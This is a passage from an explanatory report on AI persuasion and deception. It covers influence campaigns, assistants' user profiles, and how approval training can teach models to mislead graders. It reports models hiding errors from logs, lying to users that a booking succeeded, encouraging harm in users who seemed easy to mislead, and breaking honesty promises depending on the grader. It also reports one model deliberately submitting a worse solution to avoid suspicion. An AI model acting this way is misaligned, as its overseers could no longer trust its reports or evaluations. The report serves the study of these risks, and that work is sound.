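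The results with human targets are less certain than those with the bot. The lead of o3 over human persuaders is statistically clear only when both had information about the target. Moore and colleagues also excluded more than half of the games, mostly because the target's first choice did not fit the target's values. In the third experiment, this left o3 with 18 games with the information and 23 without it. Its rise from 43 to 94 per cent is no longer statistically clear under looser exclusion rules.

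Moore and colleagues conclude that an AI system can persuade people without planning around what they believe and want. They add that o3 may have failed with the bot for other reasons, such as difficulty planning several steps ahead or dealing with an unhelpful partner. Newer models may have overcome some of these difficulties. Even o3 might not need to question people about what they believe and want if another system had already collected that information. Paleka and colleagues' agent, which writes dossiers on people from online sources, shows that this could be done cheaply.

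### Unimportant knowledge, or crude models?

One explanation for the small effect of personalisation is that modelling individuals matters little. The 0.43-point estimate comes from tens of thousands of people and has a narrow margin of error, so the personal information used in those trials clearly added little persuasive effect. Facts worked in nearly all subgroups, which suggests a reason. If the same arguments move most people in the same direction, a persuader can find good ones without knowing who will read them.

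The other explanation is that the models of people were too crude and the conversations too short. A rating, a short explanation and nine facts are not much information about a person. The studies of digital twins found that language models predict individuals' answers to new questions poorly even when given much more material. The persuaders were strangers who talked to each person for about nine minutes. The language models dated from May 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones might make better use of the same facts.

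Caffier and colleagues' mismatched posts suggest how a crude model of people could make the benefit of tailoring look smaller than it could be. If tailoring helps when the model is right about someone and hurts when it is wrong, the gains and losses will partly cancel out, and the average effect will be small. Better models would be wrong less often, so the average would rise. In Moore and colleagues' game, exact information raised o3's success against the bot from 6 to 65 per cent.

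For opinions on public policy, the first explanation fits the evidence better. A system that set out to deceive a whole society might do well enough with many plausible claims and a rough model of people in general. The second explanation is more plausible where people need different things to convince them, as the targets in the game did. A team deciding on a release is probably closer to this case, since one engineer may want to see test results and another may want to inspect the training data.

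No AI system in these trials had months of a person's messages or worked with that person for weeks, as a developer's own system might. A trial that provided this access could give the system messages from the person it was trying to persuade in some cases and from someone else in others. Because the messages would be equally detailed in both cases, comparing the results would show how much the system gained from knowing that particular person.

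## Deceiving a whole society: evidence from outside the laboratory

Persuasion trials rely on paid volunteers, but a system that set out to deceive a whole society would have to reach people and hold their attention long enough to make its case. The effects would have to last until they mattered and survive any attempts by journalists, rival campaigns and other AI systems to undo them. People would then have to act on their new beliefs in a way that gave the system power, for example by voting, paying or handing over control of something important.

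### From a conversation to a population

The average change in belief across a population is roughly

reach × engagement × persistence × effect on each person.

Reach is the share of the population that receives a message, engagement is the share of those people who then have a real conversation, and persistence is the share of the effect that remains months later. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, puts the effect in the AI Security Institute's large trials at around 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100. In the later trials against expert persuaders, about 15 per cent of the effect remained after five to ten months.

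Engagement is much lower outside the laboratory. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections that used AI chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7 per cent of targeted voters replied. The table compares such a campaign with an imaginary AI assistant that half the population already uses.

| | Text-message campaign | Widely used assistant |
|---|---|---|
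| Reach | 50 per cent (assumed) | 50 per cent (assumed) |
| Engagement | 1.7 per cent (one campaign's reply rate) | 40 per cent (assumed) |
| Effect on each person | 10 points (trials) | 10 points (trials) |
| Persistence | 15 per cent (trials) | 15 per cent (trials) |
| Average shift some months later | 0.013 points | 0.3 points |
| Average shift before any fading | 0.085 points | 2 points |

The assistant moves opinion about 24 times as far as the campaign, although it is no more persuasive in conversation. Even a 2-point shift in opinion would not mean that 2 per cent of votes changed, because many people can become slightly more favourable to a policy without changing sides.

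Some of the example's assumptions overstate the persuader's effect. It assumes that everyone who replied to a text had a full conversation and responded as strongly as paid volunteers, and it leaves out opposition. A rival with an equally good system could cancel much of the effect. On the other hand, the example allows only one conversation per person, whereas an assistant could return to a subject every week.

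The cost of reaching people also limits what a campaign gains from better persuasion. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimated by simulation that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a language model, compared with $100 by traditional methods. At those rates, a campaign with a fixed budget would persuade between about a third more people and twice as many. They conclude that chatbots probably do not yet pose a substantial threat to democratic societies, but that this could change if it became easier to get large numbers of people to talk to chatbots.

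It is harder to measure how much power someone can gain by changing people's beliefs. In the previous section's donation experiment, a conversation with an AI system raised the average gift to charity by 21.3 pence. A million such conversations would raise about £213,000 if each person had a spare pound to divide.

### What influence campaigns have achieved

OpenAI regularly bans accounts that use its models for covert political influence and publishes what it finds. It rates how far each campaign's content spread on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, reports that few campaigns rate above 1 or 2. In a Michigan Public (2024) report on an early group of these campaigns, OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo said that AI helped with volume and translation but not with the main difficulty of getting the content in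 front of people in a credible way.

Two campaigns described in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published in October 2026, largely overcame that difficulty. OpenAI gave a Russian campaign in Latin America a 5, its first rating that high. It gave an Iranian campaign a 4 for planting articles in news outlets and a 2 for its social media comments.

The Russian operators apparently controlled a research organisation, the Social Research Center, through an invented leader called Mia Clark. Its employees in Latin America produced most of its material and seem not to have known that they were working for Russians. The operators also made fakes. Johnson describes a fake recording, released during protests in Bolivia in May 2026, in which a supposed employee of the state water company said that the government was about to shut off water to La Paz. The government denied this.

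Much of what is known about the campaign comes from reports the operators wrote to their superiors with ChatGPT's help. In one, they said they had posed as an education authority in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) found outside support for part of this account. A Peruvian outlet had reported one such event, and a Polish report about it led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country.

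The operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that the operators' claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value". A rating of 5 also does not mean that many people changed their minds. NPR reports that OpenAI considered this its widest-reaching case because a political figure had responded in public. That politician's audience probably needed no persuading about Bandera.

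The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and write to editors. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), roughly a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers, but that doesn't show how many people read the articles, and Johnson reports that they often drew few comments or reactions.

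These accounts give no evidence that either campaign modelled individual readers. OpenAI said both closely resembled complex campaigns from before AI, with some of the work made easier. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, saw a larger role for AI in the Iranian case. He told NPR that it had helped the operators write convincingly enough for legitimate outlets to publish what they wrote.

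Both campaigns did best when they deceived a few people who already had an audience. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI sees the same pattern across the 30 covert campaigns it has exposed in two and a half years. Those that got content into real news outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. A system trying to mislead a society might therefore begin with editors, officials and other people the public trusts. There are few enough of them that modelling each one in detail is practical, even if modelling every citizen is not.

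### Attempts to profile people individually

The best-documented recent attempt to combine individual profiles with AI-written propaganda involves GoLaxy, a Chinese company. Defense One (2025) reports that a research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded it in 2010, and that direct government control has not been publicly confirmed. Goldstein and Benson published a collection of the company's internal papers in *The GoLaxy Documents*, through Vanderbilt University.

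The Record describes the method as collecting millions of items from social media, building psychological profiles from them and using generative AI to write messages that fit those profiles. The documents include profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and thought leaders. An essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) adds that the company had profiles of over 5,000 accounts belonging to Taiwanese people, along with maps of Taiwan's government institutions that recorded their attitudes towards China.

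GoLaxy's claims for its software go much further. According to a New York Times report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the company privately claimed it could reshape public opinion on the Chinese government's behalf with a "Smart Propaganda System" that precisely targeted individual internet users. A company seeking government work has good reason to exaggerate such abilities. GoLaxy denied the allegations when the documents came to light, and Axios reported in *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that it could not independently verify the documents, which were not yet public.

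Even if every document is genuine, the profiles are not evidence that anyone used them. The Salt Lake Tribune essay says that the company's active campaigns appeared to be confined to the Indo-Pacific region, so the American profiles may have been preparation for work that never happened. Compiling such profiles is also less impressive now than it was in 2025. Paleka and colleagues paid roughly $100 per dossier for their AI agent's research, and at that price, profiles of some 2,100 Americans would cost about $210,000. The reported documents establish an interest in targeting individuals, but they don't measure whether the targeting changed what anyone believed.

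Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, made similar claims a decade earlier. It became notorious in 2018 for building personality profiles of American voters from data taken from tens of millions of Facebook users. The US Federal Trade Commission ruled in 2019 that the company had deceived Facebook users to collect the data. The UK's Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, reported to Parliament in October 2020 that the company's methods mostly relied on commonly available technology. Its models had some success with the people whose data they were trained on, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else, and some of its staff doubted them.

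The investigations confirmed that Cambridge Analytica had misused data but found little evidence for its reputation for controlling minds. Its models had the weakness one would expect from Dezfouli and colleagues' experiments, since a campaign needs predictions about people and messages that were not in the model's training data.

### The case that real-world persuasion is weak

Tadepalli argues that if AI systems were as powerful outside the laboratory as the trials suggest, somebody would have noticed by now. Every political campaign and intelligence agency has access to them. Campaigns in the 2026 midterms spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans spent about 90 per cent of that. If the advertisements had changed many minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than their polls. Instead, polls in key races underestimated Democrats by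 about 4 points.

This is good evidence against an enormous effect, but weak evidence against a small one. Polls can be wrong by 4 points for many reasons, which would easily hide the 2-point shift in the worked example. The spending figure also covers advertisements made with AI, most of which voters would have watched like any other advertisement, whereas the trials found the largest effects in conversations.

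Campaign chatbots resemble the trials more closely, and Tadepalli relies on their low reply rate. That rate doesn't measure how persuasive the chatbots were with the people who did reply. The campaigns described in CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) mainly wanted to hear from more voters and only sometimes tried to persuade them.

For influence campaigns, Tadepalli cites a 2024 report, OpenAI's first, in which OpenAI rated none of the five campaigns above 2. The October 2026 ratings weaken this part of the argument but do not overturn it, because the Russian and Iranian campaigns succeeded more through invented organisations and willing editors than through unusually persuasive writing.

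Tadepalli's explanation is that trials make persuasion unusually easy because participants volunteer their attention, probably don't hold their views very strongly, and trust the AI by default. Simon also considers persuasiveness the "easy" part, and thinks it is difficult to get someone's attention and harder still to shift an established opinion.

The point about weakly held views is the least secure. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes a 2024 trial by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories, which people often hold firmly, by 20 per cent. The reduction lasted at least two months. However, the trial used AI to move people away from beliefs that were probably false, and the facts would be less help to a system promoting false beliefs.

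Linch also describes a study in which researchers in Zurich secretly used GPT-4o to write comments on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post their opinions and invite others to argue against them. The AI accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of the forum's users for changing minds. Some used invented identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. The researchers abandoned the study after a public outcry.

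These Reddit users did not know they were in an experiment, so the result is hard to attribute to the politeness of paid volunteers. But they had come to the forum to hear counterarguments, so they gave the AI attention it would have struggled to get elsewhere. Together with the low reply rate to campaign texts, this suggests that AI systems keep much of their persuasiveness outside the laboratory, and that real-world campaigns mostly fail because they don't get a conversation started. Linch nonetheless gives more weight to the lack of visible effects, and places current systems somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in the broadest sense.

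### Campaigns that nobody sees

One reply to the sceptics is that a successful covert campaign would be hard to find. OpenAI can detect a campaign only if the people running it use OpenAI's models and its investigators recognise what they are doing. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The same person had asked it to edit status reports on other campaigns, and OpenAI inferred from those requests that there was a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort against critics of the Chinese government. If this person had used a freely available model on a private computer, OpenAI would probably not have learned about any of these campaigns.

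The known cases may therefore overrepresent careless operators. The Russians drew attention to themselves partly by using ChatGPT for office paperwork. But operators can hide their identity much more easily than the results of their campaign. If millions of people came to believe something false, the belief would show up in surveys and news reports even if nobody could trace its source. So secrecy is a poor explanation for the absence of very large successes, though it explains well why small or local ones go unnoticed.

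Opposition also varies greatly between countries. The German Marshall Fund (2026) describes how private firms in China have become part of the state's system of censorship, surveillance and propaganda. A government that can remove competing messages doesn't need its own to be as persuasive. Evidence from elections in which both sides campaign freely may therefore understate what the same technology could do where one side controls the media.

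Another reply is that political use of conversational AI has barely begun. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes chatbots that are trained to sound like candidates, hold personal conversations with thousands of voters at once, and record what each voter wants. Campaigns use these records to shape later messages. Even if few voters reply in the first election, campaigns still have data on those who did, who are also the most likely to talk to a chatbot next time.

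### Assistants that already have people's attention

The problem of attention hardly applies to the AI assistants that people consult every day, because users start the conversations. Users also often trust the answers and reveal a great deal about themselves. An assistant that deceived its users, whether on its own or at its owner's direction, could skip the steps at which outside campaigns usually fail.

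Some assistants also keep notes on their users. Zannettou (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 entries that ChatGPT had stored in its memory about 80 people. ChatGPT had created 96 per cent of them without being asked. Just over half contained psychological insights about the user, and 28 per cent contained personal data as European law defines it. Most entries (84 per cent) were directly grounded in what the user had said. The assistant collects such a profile during ordinary use, whereas an outside campaign would have to piece it together from public posts.

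Personal information added little to political persuasion in the trials, but none of them tested months of accumulated memories.

ChatGPT already exposes users to commercial influence through advertisements. *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries* (Kitson, 2026) reports a preliminary study in which the marketing firm SE Ranking sent 50,000 prompts in 20 categories and found advertisements in 25 to 30 per cent of commercial queries. According to *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026), the advertisements appear on the free plan and the cheaper Go plan, and ChatGPT chooses them by the topic of the current conversation, without using past chats or memories. The company behind ChatGPT holds detailed information about many users and sells advertisers access to their attention, but it could change its policy of not using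 past chats and memories to choose advertisements.

Anyone can see labelled advertisements, and an outside firm like SE Ranking can count them. A slanted answer would be much harder to detect. If an assistant adapted the answer to what it remembered about one user, a researcher who asked the same question from a new account would get a different answer, and the user would have nothing to compare theirs with.

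Assistants might also become better at holding attention. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes long-running studies at the AI Security Institute in which people sought more companionship from AI systems over time while enjoying it less. People became most attached to systems that sought a relationship to a moderate degree. A system has many more chances to influence someone who keeps returning to it than it has in a single trial conversation, though these findings aren't evidence of deception.

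### What the record says about more capable systems

If outside campaigns could use present AI systems to swing national opinion by 10 or 20 points, the midterms and the many exposed influence campaigns would very probably have shown it. This evidence could not detect a shift of a point or two, or a slow change in what millions of people hear from their AI assistants.

Extending this conclusion to much more capable systems is risky, because the success rates of the steps from conversation to power multiply together. In the worked example, raising engagement from 1.7 to 40 per cent made a persuader 24 times as effective without improving its arguments. Effects that have long been negligible could therefore grow quickly once one weak step improved. The evidence also mostly concerns people who used AI to save themselves work, and includes little about a system that plans its own campaign, coordinates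 thousands of conversations and learns from each of them.

In *Persuasion as Market Making*, Binder (2026) describes how such a system could get attention honestly. The easiest way to persuade people to do something is to find an action that benefits them and present true evidence that it does. A very capable system could look for actions that benefit both the other person and itself, much as a trader profits by arranging exchanges that both sides want. Binder argues that honest persuasion alone would probably make a sufficiently intelligent system far more persuasive than any human.

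People have good reason to listen to a system that keeps offering them good bargains, so its influence could grow without any deception. The system would also gain their trust, and the theory of persuasion shows that people who already trust a source are much easier to mislead. A system that planned to deceive them might have no reason to do so until it was likely to succeed, and until then its public record would look the same as an honest system's.

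## Systems trained on human approval that learn to mislead their graders

An AI system's developers already study its output and pay graders to rate it, so the system doesn't have to win their attention as an outside campaign would. Training on those ratings can teach the system what convinces graders, even if it has no information about who they are. It could therefore become good at misleading its developers without compiling a profile of them.

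### How approval becomes a training signal

Developers have trained ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and many other assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Graders choose which of two answers they prefer. Asking people about every answer would cost too much, so developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict these choices. They then adjust the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for differing too much from its earlier behaviour.

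A reward model is a model of people, because it predicts what they will approve of, and RLHF searches for answers that it scores highly. As in Dezfouli and colleagues' experiments, some of these answers will work only on the reward model, and some will also work on people.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish between an answer's correctness, its approval by a grader with limited time, and its score from the reward model. RLHF directly raises only the score. All three tend to rise together when graders can easily check an answer. If they can't, a wrong answer that looks right scores as high as a right one, and training will favour it if it is also easier to produce.

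### The human simulator

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery too complicated for people to follow. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people judge the predicted footage. Some sequences keep the diamond safe, but others let a thief take it while the camera still shows it in place.

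To predict the footage correctly in the second case, the system must somehow take the tampering into account. To access that knowledge, its developers train an added component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They can train it only on cases where people are sure of the answer.

Two different reporters would do equally well in that training. The direct translator puts what the system has worked out into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage and gives that as its answer.

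| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and tampers with the camera undetectably | Diamond | No | Yes |

The training cases resemble the top two rows, where the reporters give the same answers. Their answers differ only in the bottom row, where the developers most need the truth. If graders sometimes make mistakes in the training cases, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces their mistakes.

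Christiano and colleagues argue that nobody has a good reason to rule out training producing the human simulator, though they don't claim that it necessarily would. They look for training methods that would work even in the worst case. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal that uses pairs of imagined worlds with identical footage, one with the diamond and one without. A human simulator must give the same answer in both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers differ. The centre's later *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* still addresses how to tell whether the diamond is safe or the camera has been tampered with.

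A human simulator would contain the kind of model that Critch and Krueger worried about, since it predicts what people will believe after seeing something new. Its developers would have built that model by accident while trying to get honest answers.

### Graders who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result about graders who see an incomplete record of a system's work, such as a log file. In the paper's model, a grader considers what might have happened, given the record, and judges the work by its expected value. A system trained on these judgements learns to maximise how good its work looks on average, which may differ from how good it is.

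In one of their examples, an AI assistant has installed a graphics driver and can also try to install CUDA, a package that depends on it. The attempt works half the time. The assistant can leave any error message in the log or add a command that discards it. Successfully installing CUDA is worth 11, stopping after installing the driver is worth 1, a failure with an error message is worth −4, and a hidden failure is worth −5.

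If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the grader can't tell whether the assistant stopped or whether it hid a failure. A grader who considers these equally likely values the log at −2, the average of 1 and −5. The grader therefore rates a hidden failure above an admitted one, even though the hidden failure is worse.

| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value as the grader sees it |
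|---|---|---|
| Tries, and leaves errors in the log | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries, and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 |
| Stops after the driver | 1 | −2 |

Training on this grader's judgements teaches the assistant to hide errors, even though the grader already assumes a 50% chance that a failure occurred when the log shows no errors. With these values, hiding errors would stop earning better ratings only if the grader put that probability above five in six.

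An extremely suspicious grader causes a different problem. Suppose the installation works only one time in ten, and the grader is 90 per cent sure that a silent log conceals a failure. The assistant would do best to stop after the driver, for a value of 1. But stopping would look like a cover-up to the grader, so training teaches the assistant to attempt the installation and log the likely failure, for an average value of −2.5. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, which means accepting a worse result to make a better impression.

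Their theorem applies whenever the behaviour that looks best to graders is not the best behaviour. The best-looking behaviour must then make graders overestimate the system more than the best behaviour would, sacrifice real value so that they underestimate it less, or both. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, a record that depends only on what happened, and graders who usually but not always prefer what looks better to them.

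Lang and colleagues use the same definition of deception as the survey *AI Deception*, and their proof doesn't require the assistant to have any intent. The problem would disappear if graders knew exactly how the system behaved and reasoned perfectly. Knowing that the assistant hides errors, they would correctly interpret a log that shows none, just as Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge takes the prosecutor's methods into account. But in practice, graders rate the system because they don't yet know how it behaves.

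### Do graders approve more wrong answers?

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes people more likely to accept a model's mistakes. In a reading task, a small language model answered a question about a long story by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. Thirty-five graders, who could consult the story, had three minutes to decide which option was correct. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

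The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, once with a reward model made for the task and once with a general one based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the problem's two simplest tests, because graders in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Training | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved before (per cent) | Wrong answers approved after (per cent) |
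|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. After training, when the reading model was wrong, it invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model's faulty programs were harder to read but could still pass all the tests that graders wrote.

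The training behind these well-known results had serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, report that the reading task's reward models were never given the story, so they could score how convincing an argument sounded but could not check it. The software also cut the stories so short for the answering model that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88 per cent no longer contained enough information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model ended up choosing the same letter, A or B, about 98 per cent of the time.

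They then reran the reading task with the general reward model. They used a newer language model, let it reason before answering, and showed both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, and the reward model's score also rose. When they cut the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but it didn't fall as it had in the original training. The model's arguments might still have become more convincing to people, but the rerun did not test this.

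Wen and colleagues told the critics that limited information was part of the design, although their paper doesn't mention it. Their study illustrates what can happen when a system can't find the right answer and the reward model can't recognise it, but it is a poor guide to how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. The programming result is also less certain than it looked, because the software truncated about a third of those problems too, and nobody has rerun that part of the study.

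Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when RLHF makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. In the simplest case, every agreeing answer scores g points more than every correcting one, and training multiplies the odds of agreement by

e^(βg),

where β measures how strongly the training pushes towards high scores. A model that originally agreed 20 per cent of the time would agree 40 per cent of the time if βg were 1, and 65 per cent if it were 2. If corrections score higher, g is negative and the same training makes the model more truthful.

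Shapira and colleagues tested which case is more common, using factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. For each question they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. On those questions, picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger number of candidates increased agreement, while on the others it reduced it. Approval training therefore seems to improve honesty on most such questions and reduce it on a large minority.

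Shapira and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that the bias towards agreement is strongest when the person who asks the question also rates the answer, because people may reward a model for sharing their misconceptions. If they are right, developers who question their own system and rate its answers would be more likely than independent graders to reinforce this bias.

### Targeting the users who can be misled

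Some developers also train on feedback from ordinary users, such as thumbs up or down. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated this with language models playing the users. They repeatedly had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, talk to the simulated users, then trained it on the ratings those users gave.

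In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and got an error message the user could not see. Users tended to give poor ratings when it mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, users wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour such as drug use or violence, and the assistant learned to give it. These changes appeared within a few rounds of training. Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, about three times the size of the Llama model, also became much more harmful.

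Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy-like conversations so that most users gave good ratings only to good advice. Even when just 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the assistant learned to identify those users from their background descriptions and behaved properly with everyone else. These descriptions implied that the users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the assistant could also learn to target vulnerable users from other cues.

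This selectiveness made the problem hard to detect. The assistant that targeted 2 per cent of users scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Some attempts to prevent the behaviour went wrong. When a second AI system removed harmful conversations from the booking assistant's training data, the assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

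The simulation shows that training can produce targeting if some users reward harmful answers and the system can recognise them. It doesn't measure how many real users do so, and the researchers call some of the simulated feedback unrealistic. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) provides some evidence from real users, whose "love" reactions served as a training signal. Across ten past updates, a reward model's predictions of how often users would give this reaction had a 0.95 correlation with how often they did, so developers can predict real users' approval well, at least on average. But the paper warns that this signal mainly captures a positive tone, and recommends combining it with separate checks for accuracy and safety.

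Williams and colleagues point out that paid graders should be harder to target than users, because a system usually has no information about the individual who will rate its answer. It can learn only what works on graders in general. This protection weakens when graders talk to the system themselves, because they reveal things about themselves. Developers who work with their own system every day are therefore more like its users than like anonymous graders.

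### Newer models and what they believe about the grader

Much recent training uses automatic graders, such as programs that check whether code passes its tests. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) investigated whether models trained this way act on what they believe the grader rewards. They used unreleased versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that left out safety training.

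The researchers trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

A version from late in the run broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when its documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9 per cent of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. An earlier version broke it 40 and 24 per cent of the time, respectively. More training made the model's honesty depend much more on which kind of grader the documents described.

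The same trend appeared in harmless coding style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. During training, the model increasingly favoured the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or OpenAI's leaders. Its choices between authorities other than the grader changed comparatively little. In a version of another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, that had learned to cheat on tests, changing the model's beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

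The researchers used invented documents instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because models may recognise a stated preference as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader's and the user's preferences as a test and followed the user's. A developer who described such a conflict to a model might therefore conclude that it was loyal to users when it was only trying to pass the test.

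The experiment shows that training for reward can make a model act on its beliefs about its grader, which a system would have to do to mislead its developers deliberately. Because these graders were programs, the experiment doesn't show that the models had learned to predict what people believe.

### Habits and plans

A system can mislead people out of habit, by repeating whatever scored well in training. It can also mislead them as part of a plan, by choosing an answer because it predicts the answer will give someone a false belief that serves its goals. Graders may be equally mistaken in both cases, but a system with a plan could adapt to a new grader or safety check, while a habit might stop working when circumstances change.

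The model's behavior in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment is best explained by habit. The model usually lacked the part of the story that contained the answer, so it could hardly have planned to conceal it. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) attributes a wider range of misleading language, including vague wording and unverified claims, to the same kind of training, and argues that this training makes models indifferent to the truth. An indifferent model would say whatever scored best, whether or not it was true.

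Williams and colleagues' booking assistant is harder to classify. It had received the error message but told users the opposite. When the researchers let a model from the therapy setting write out its reasoning, it was often willing to manipulate users, almost always on the grounds that this was for their own good. But the model had learned to encourage harmful behaviour without writing out any reasoning, so these explanations may be rationalisations of behaviour it had already learned.

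In the o3 experiment, changing the model's beliefs about the grader changed what it did, so its behaviour was more than a fixed habit. But giving a grader what it rewards is different from planning to deceive it. The clearest sign of such planning is in a report cited by Højmark and colleagues from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. A Claude Mythos model had obtained the correct answers to a task without authorisation, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model had predicted what an overseer would believe and changed its work to prevent that belief. This single episode shows that such reasoning can occur, but not how often it does.

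No system in these experiments misled people to get itself released. A system that misled people only out of habit could still contribute to a premature release if it led developers to believe that a faulty system was safe, which would be a case of Critch and Krueger's unrecognised misalignment. Approval training seems less likely to cause unrecognised prepotence, because graders usually reward competence and a system that hid its abilities would tend to score worse. Claude Mythos' weaker solution is an exception, since the model made itself look less capable to avoid attention.

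## Misleading the people who decide on release: cases and outside reviews

A false impression can cause a premature release only if it survives developers' pre-launch checks. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable unless reduced. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises leaving a margin of safety when setting these thresholds, because estimates of risk are uncertain. A model that could fool its testers could hide almost any other fault, and the paper classes the deception of evaluators as a risk that cuts across the others.

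### What a release decision rests on

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company then ran on new models. It scored them with automated tests on subjects such as maths and coding, and experienced staff talked to them to judge their behaviour. Safety tests looked mainly for harm that a malicious user could do, and a bad result could block the launch. For its most advanced models, OpenAI also checked whether they could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and had people inside and outside the company look for new risks. A small number of users also tried each model, and OpenAI looked at how they rated and used it. The company ran some tests for deception, but mostly to track progress and seldom to block a launch.

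Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses whether the model could help people build weapons, carry out cyberattacks or manipulate others, and whether people might lose control of it. When assessing weapons risks, Google also considered whether the model might recognise tests or deliberately underperform in them. Google treats harmful manipulation as misuse, in which a person uses the model against other people. A model that misled Google's own staff would come under loss of control.

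Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses eight claims to argue that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models is low. One is that the company is very unlikely to have missed severe, pervasive misalignment. Another is that its safeguards would probably prevent the faults it knows about from causing a catastrophe. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Such a review might catch errors, but it also gives a model a direct way to influence the people who judge it.

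| Stage | What the deciders rely on | How a false impression could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Scores | The model recognises the test, or no test covers the fault |
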